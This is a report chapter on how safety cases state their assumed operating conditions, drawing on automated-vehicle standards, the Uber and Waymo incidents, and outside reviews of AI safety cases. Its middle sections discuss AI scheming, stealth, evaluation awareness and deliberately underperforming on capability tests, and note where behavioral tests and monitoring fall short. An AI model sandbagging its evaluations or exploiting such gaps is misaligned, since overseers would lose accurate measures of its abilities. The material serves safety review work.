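Makers of automated vehicles state much of their assumed set as an operational design domain, which typically covers road types, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. This is much better than just stating "normal conditions". But a vehicle can be on an approved road in approved weather and still meet something its designers left out, because a description of places and weather includes little about what people will do there.

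The safety standard ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm by testing | Change the design or restrict its use, then test again |
| Unknown | No action needed, though some will turn up in testing | Search for them, and show that the remaining risk is low enough |

A scenario is hazardous in this sense if the vehicle's behavior in it could lead to harm. Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups, and a probe that exposes a new failure moves a scenario from unknown to known. A known scenario can still be outside the assumed set. For example, the delivery company knows about snow, but its robot can't handle it.

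UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case and keep checking it after release. They attach safety performance indicators to its claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. The standard also lists many conditions and faults that developers have to consider, which makes it harder to leave something out by accident.

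### The Uber crash and the Waymo closures

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, and it didn't predict her path correctly. The board reported that the system's design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians.

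Any driver could have named jaywalking as a hazard. Comparing a list of ordinary street events with the list of things the software allowed for would have shown that jaywalking was missing, which more tests with pedestrians on crosswalks would not have done. Uber relied on a human operator to handle events outside the assumed set, and the operator was looking at a phone. The investigators gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

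Waymo's record in 2026 is far better, but it shows a subtler problem. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On November 11, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

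I see no conflict between the crash record and the closure incidents. The crash record is strong evidence about the mix of conditions Waymo's cars usually meet, and freeway closures are a tiny part of that mix. The closure incidents would not have changed the 82% figure even if they had happened before June, because they caused no injuries. A safety case built on that figure alone would therefore miss them. Several cars also made the same mistake. Cars that share software can fail together, so a hundred cars arriving at one closure are not a hundred independent trials.

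Waymo may well have included construction closures in its list of conditions, in which case this was a failure inside the assumed set and not a gap in it. Either way, withdrawing from freeways while continuing on city streets was sensible, because it removed the conditions in doubt and kept those for which the evidence was good.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

Language models don't have a map or a weather limit, so their developers find it harder to state an assumed set. Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The argument has two steps:

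1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
2. The model did poorly on tests of both, so it lacks at least one of them.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months trying to break this argument and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and for being unusually open about its weak points. The safety case's headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", left out the assumed set, and the reviewers found it much broader than an argument about scheming inside one company.

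To challenge the first step, the reviewers looked for severe harm that needed no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they are weak evidence about how a schemer would behave, but they show that ordinary oversight can let a single damaging change through.

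Their main attack on the second step was a counter-case, a structured argument that the original case doesn't justify its conclusion. It has six parts:

- The model may have deliberately done badly on the tests, and DeepMind gave no argument to rule this out.
- Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness measure the same ability, which is noticing that a task requires a change to a configuration file. The reviewers count about three distinct tests.
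- Only two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support. Two others are weak evidence against the claim.
- Tests that treat the model as a sealed box cannot establish the very low failure rates that safety-critical industries expect, around one in a billion.
- The tests record what the model did, so they can't separate a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and doesn't act on it.
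- DeepMind never argued that behavioral tests are a sufficient kind of evidence for a claim this serious.

The reviewers think any one of these criticisms, if strong enough, would undermine the claim. I find the point about the 11 tests the most damaging, because anyone can check it by reading the tests, and because it is the mistake this report is about, which is to treat results from one narrow family as broad coverage. The one-in-a-billion standard is less persuasive as a criticism of this case. By the rule of three, meeting it would take three billion tests without a failure, so it rules out every safety case that relies on testing alone. The reviewers would probably accept that conclusion, since they also want other kinds of evidence.

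They rated the test results as moderate support for the narrow claim that the model lacks these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in deployment. One reason is that the tests mostly covered the model alone in a single session, whereas in deployment it might have tools, memory and information that others give it.

The review has limits. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company used the safety case to decide on deployment or wrote it as exploratory research. They judged it by the stricter standard. Several of their defeaters came from DeepMind's list. They objected that DeepMind expected its case to hold despite these defeaters, without estimating the risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

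### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the numbered claims in its section on misalignment, which covers models acting against their developers' intentions. Threat modeling means working out how harm could occur, so the claim is that the assumed set of dangers is wide enough. Many safety cases would leave this important assumption in a context entry rather than state it as a claim. The section also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

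METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

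That last doubt makes the original finding much less valuable, because the methods might have produced a low risk estimate either way. The reviewers' agreement therefore rests on what they believe about the models' abilities, and it will stop being valid as those abilities grow. A safety case that depends on a model being too weak to do harm should name the relevant ability and the level at which the case stops applying.

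Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. Examples that were in the internal version but not the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer who sees only the public version of a case should allow for this kind of difference.

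METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A threshold is a poor trigger if informed people can disagree about whether a model has passed it.

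### Ways of finding defeaters

Developers are badly placed to find flaws in their own safety case because they are trying to show that the system is safe. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend having other people argue that it is unsafe, much as a court hears both a defense lawyer and a prosecutor. The search for flaws starts within the team, then moves to colleagues who did not work on the case, and then to outsiders. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defense system that found a risk of accidental launch.

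A defeater that survives investigation affects more than the entry it targets. In Assurance 2.0, the method that both groups of reviewers led by Barrett used, the challenged claim loses its support, and so does every claim above it that depends on it. Four methods help people to find or record defeaters:

| Method | What people produce | How it helps with the assumed set | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
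| Checklist | Answers to standard questions | Prompts authors to look for circular reasoning | Easy to tick without thinking |
| Defeater card | A page about one doubt | Separates the doubt, its hidden assumption and the limits of the fix | Doesn't find doubts that nobody has raised |
| Counter-case | A full argument against the conclusion | Attacks the set as a whole | Takes time and expertise |
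| Discovery-driven pattern | A case that changes as new hazards appear | Treats the set as unfinished | Can turn each discovery into another in-set test |

The checklist from Barrett, Fox and colleagues includes a check for circularity, which occurs when part of the case relies on the conclusion it is meant to support. Its example is a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lack the ability being tested. An author could apply the same check to the delivery robot and notice that the same program made both the training scenarios and the tests.

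Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain in *Defeater Cards* that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work." Their card has entries for what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developers will respond. In one example, a drone flying out of its pilot's sight combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case treated the sensors as backups for each other, but when they were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their errors, and the drone switched between "avoid" and "ignore". The card records the hidden assumption that sensor noise is the same in every environment.

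The same card shows why it helps to have the fields side by side. It lists glare near the horizon and partial cloud cover as triggers, and radar clutter as another cause of disagreement between sensors. The fix, which stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun, deals with glare but not radar clutter, and according to the card, some drones can't use it at all. A reviewer would have missed this in a one-line entry marked "mitigated". Gohar and colleagues warn that developers could still practice "defeater hacking", filling in cards for minor doubts and leaving out the serious ones. They have tried the cards on only a few systems and have not yet run a study with users.

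The discovery-driven evaluation pattern from Lee and colleagues starts from the fact that nobody can list all of an AI system's hazards before testing it. It limits the top claim to a stated context and stated controls. When testers discover a hazard, the developers explain its cause, fix it, test again and update the case. This is a good way to keep a case current, but retesting a repaired hazard is an in-set test, because the hazard is now part of the design. Each round therefore also needs new probes and a count of the new hazards found. If the tenth round finds as many as the first, the developers still have many hazards left to find.

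For a small system, I would start with the checklist and write cards for the few doubts that could change the decision. A counter-case is worth the extra months when failure could kill people or when the developer has a lot to gain from approval.

### Whether listing "unknown unknowns" changes anything

The checklist from Barrett, Fox and colleagues also asks whether the authors have acknowledged that some risks are inherently unpredictable. A skeptic could fairly object that this acknowledgment changes nothing, because every developer can write it and it is equally true of safe and dangerous systems. It may even do harm if a reader takes it as a sign that somebody has dealt with the problem.

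The entry is useful only when it commits the developer to something. The checklist's own example also includes a monitoring plan for unforeseen risks. For the delivery robot, the entry could include the 0.6% limit on δ, the person responsible for monitoring it, and the value at which deliveries stop. Reviewers can check all of these, and the developer can turn out to be wrong about them.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues recognize that this is only a partial answer. Nobody can be sure that a monitor will notice something new, so the monitoring plan has its own residual doubt. The usual next step is to assess the risk from that doubt, which is very hard when the hazard is unknown. They give the example of a plan to take an AI model offline after a new type of cyberattack. They assign confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to its three steps, from detecting the attack to shutting the model down. If the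 steps are independent, confidence in the whole plan should be only 0.43.

They suggest putting more weight on resilience, which means limiting the damage whatever the cause. Halving the delivery robot's top speed cuts the energy of a top-speed collision to a quarter, whether the cause is a jaywalker, a software fault or something nobody has thought of. This argument doesn't need a list of hazards, and it is the best reply I know of to the skeptic, though it doesn't cover everything, since a slow robot can still block an ambulance.

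### Monitoring for departures from the set

After release, developers need to watch for departures from the assumed set, both across the whole fleet and within each trip. The fleet-level check tests the claim about δ. If the delivery company makes 2,000 crossings a month and δ is 0.6%, it should expect about 12 crossings outside the set. If δ is correct, there is only about a 2% chance of 20 or more in a month, so 20 is a reasonable threshold for suspending deliveries or tightening the limits. The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 work this way.

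A robot that doesn't recognize jaywalkers won't log them, so a low count can mean that few unusual events occurred or that the robot failed to detect them. To find out which, people should watch a random sample of recordings, including trips where the robot reported nothing unusual.

Within a trip, the robot has to notice that it has left the set and do something safe. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, studied this for policies that learn by imitating an expert. Their method works roughly as follows:

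1. Record the expert in the training environment, including both the situations and the expert's actions.
2. Find the candidate policies that match all of those recordings. They agree in training but may disagree elsewhere.
3. Choose one to control the system. Use recordings from the new environment to choose a small group of the others as validators.
4. Run the chosen policy until any validator would act differently, then stop.

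The method treats disagreement between policies that fit the training data equally well as a sign that the data don't determine what to do. Suppose we draw K validators and one further policy at random from the same distribution. Each of the K + 1 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the policy in control, so the chance that the extra one disagrees before any validator does is at most 1/(K + 1). 19 validators are enough to limit this chance to 5%. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to extend this to any fixed candidate, including the expert, without having to identify which candidate that is.

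The policy has two proven guarantees. It rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new environment it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. Both guarantees are necessary because a robot that never moves is safe but useless. With equal numbers of recordings from the two environments, quadrupling the recordings roughly halves both error bounds.

The guarantees depend on assumptions that a safety case would have to state:

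- The developers have recordings of the expert in the new environment, though without the expert's actions. Videos of skilled operators driving the delivery robot through snow would count. For a flood that nobody recorded, there is no guarantee.
- The two environments share the same possible situations, actions and costs, and differ only in where episodes start and how the world responds.
- The expert is one of the candidate policies. A version without this assumption has weaker guarantees.
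- The main guarantee counts only costs before the stop, so it treats a robot that halts on a railroad crossing as having done nothing wrong. Another version covers what happens next, but only if the expert takes over at once.

The method also isn't guaranteed to keep working in the new environment. Unless the change is limited in size, the policy might stop on nearly every trip.

Goel and colleagues tried the approach on a simulated lunar lander. They trained it without wind, then added a sideways wind and a stronger push at the start. In 20 repetitions, with 30 recordings from each environment and three validators, the lander almost never handed over control in calm air at suitable settings, and did so far more often in wind. The result is encouraging, but the experiment was small and used a simpler way of choosing validators than the one in the proofs. It also depended on a threshold for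 how much disagreement to allow, and the researchers chose a good value from a range by using results that a developer entering a new environment wouldn't have.

Any such monitor needs its own out-of-set tests. If the delivery company tunes its detector on the 16 unexpected crossings in the log, testing it on those same 16 shows very little about how it will perform on others. The company should keep some kinds of departure out of the tuning, then measure how often the detector detects them, how long it takes, and where the robot stops.

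### A reviewer's checklist

Reviewers should write down their own list of ways the system could cause harm before reading the developer's. They can then work through these questions:

1. What decision does the case support, and for which version of the system, including its tools, memory and human supervisors?
2. Does the top claim name the assumed set, or does it promise safety in general?
3. Which context and assumption entries would change the decision if they were false, and what evidence supports each of them?
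4. Who chose the test conditions, and did the same people, program or model also produce the training conditions?
5. How many different mechanisms do the tests cover, once near-duplicates count as one?
6. What happened in tests outside the set, and did the developers change the system after seeing those results?
7. Where does the estimate of δ come from, how old are the data, and what is its upper limit?
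8. Would the tests have given a different result if the system were unsafe?
9. Can the operator enforce the operating limits, including when conditions change partway through a task?
10. How does the system detect that it has left the set, and how often did it miss a departure in tests on unfamiliar conditions?
11. Is the response to leaving the set safe in the places where the system is likely to stop, and who takes over?
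12. Which doubts remain, who accepted the risk from each, and on what grounds?
13. Which measurement, at what value, would make the developer withdraw the claim, and who has the authority to stop the system?
14. When does the case expire, and which updates or new uses would end it sooner?
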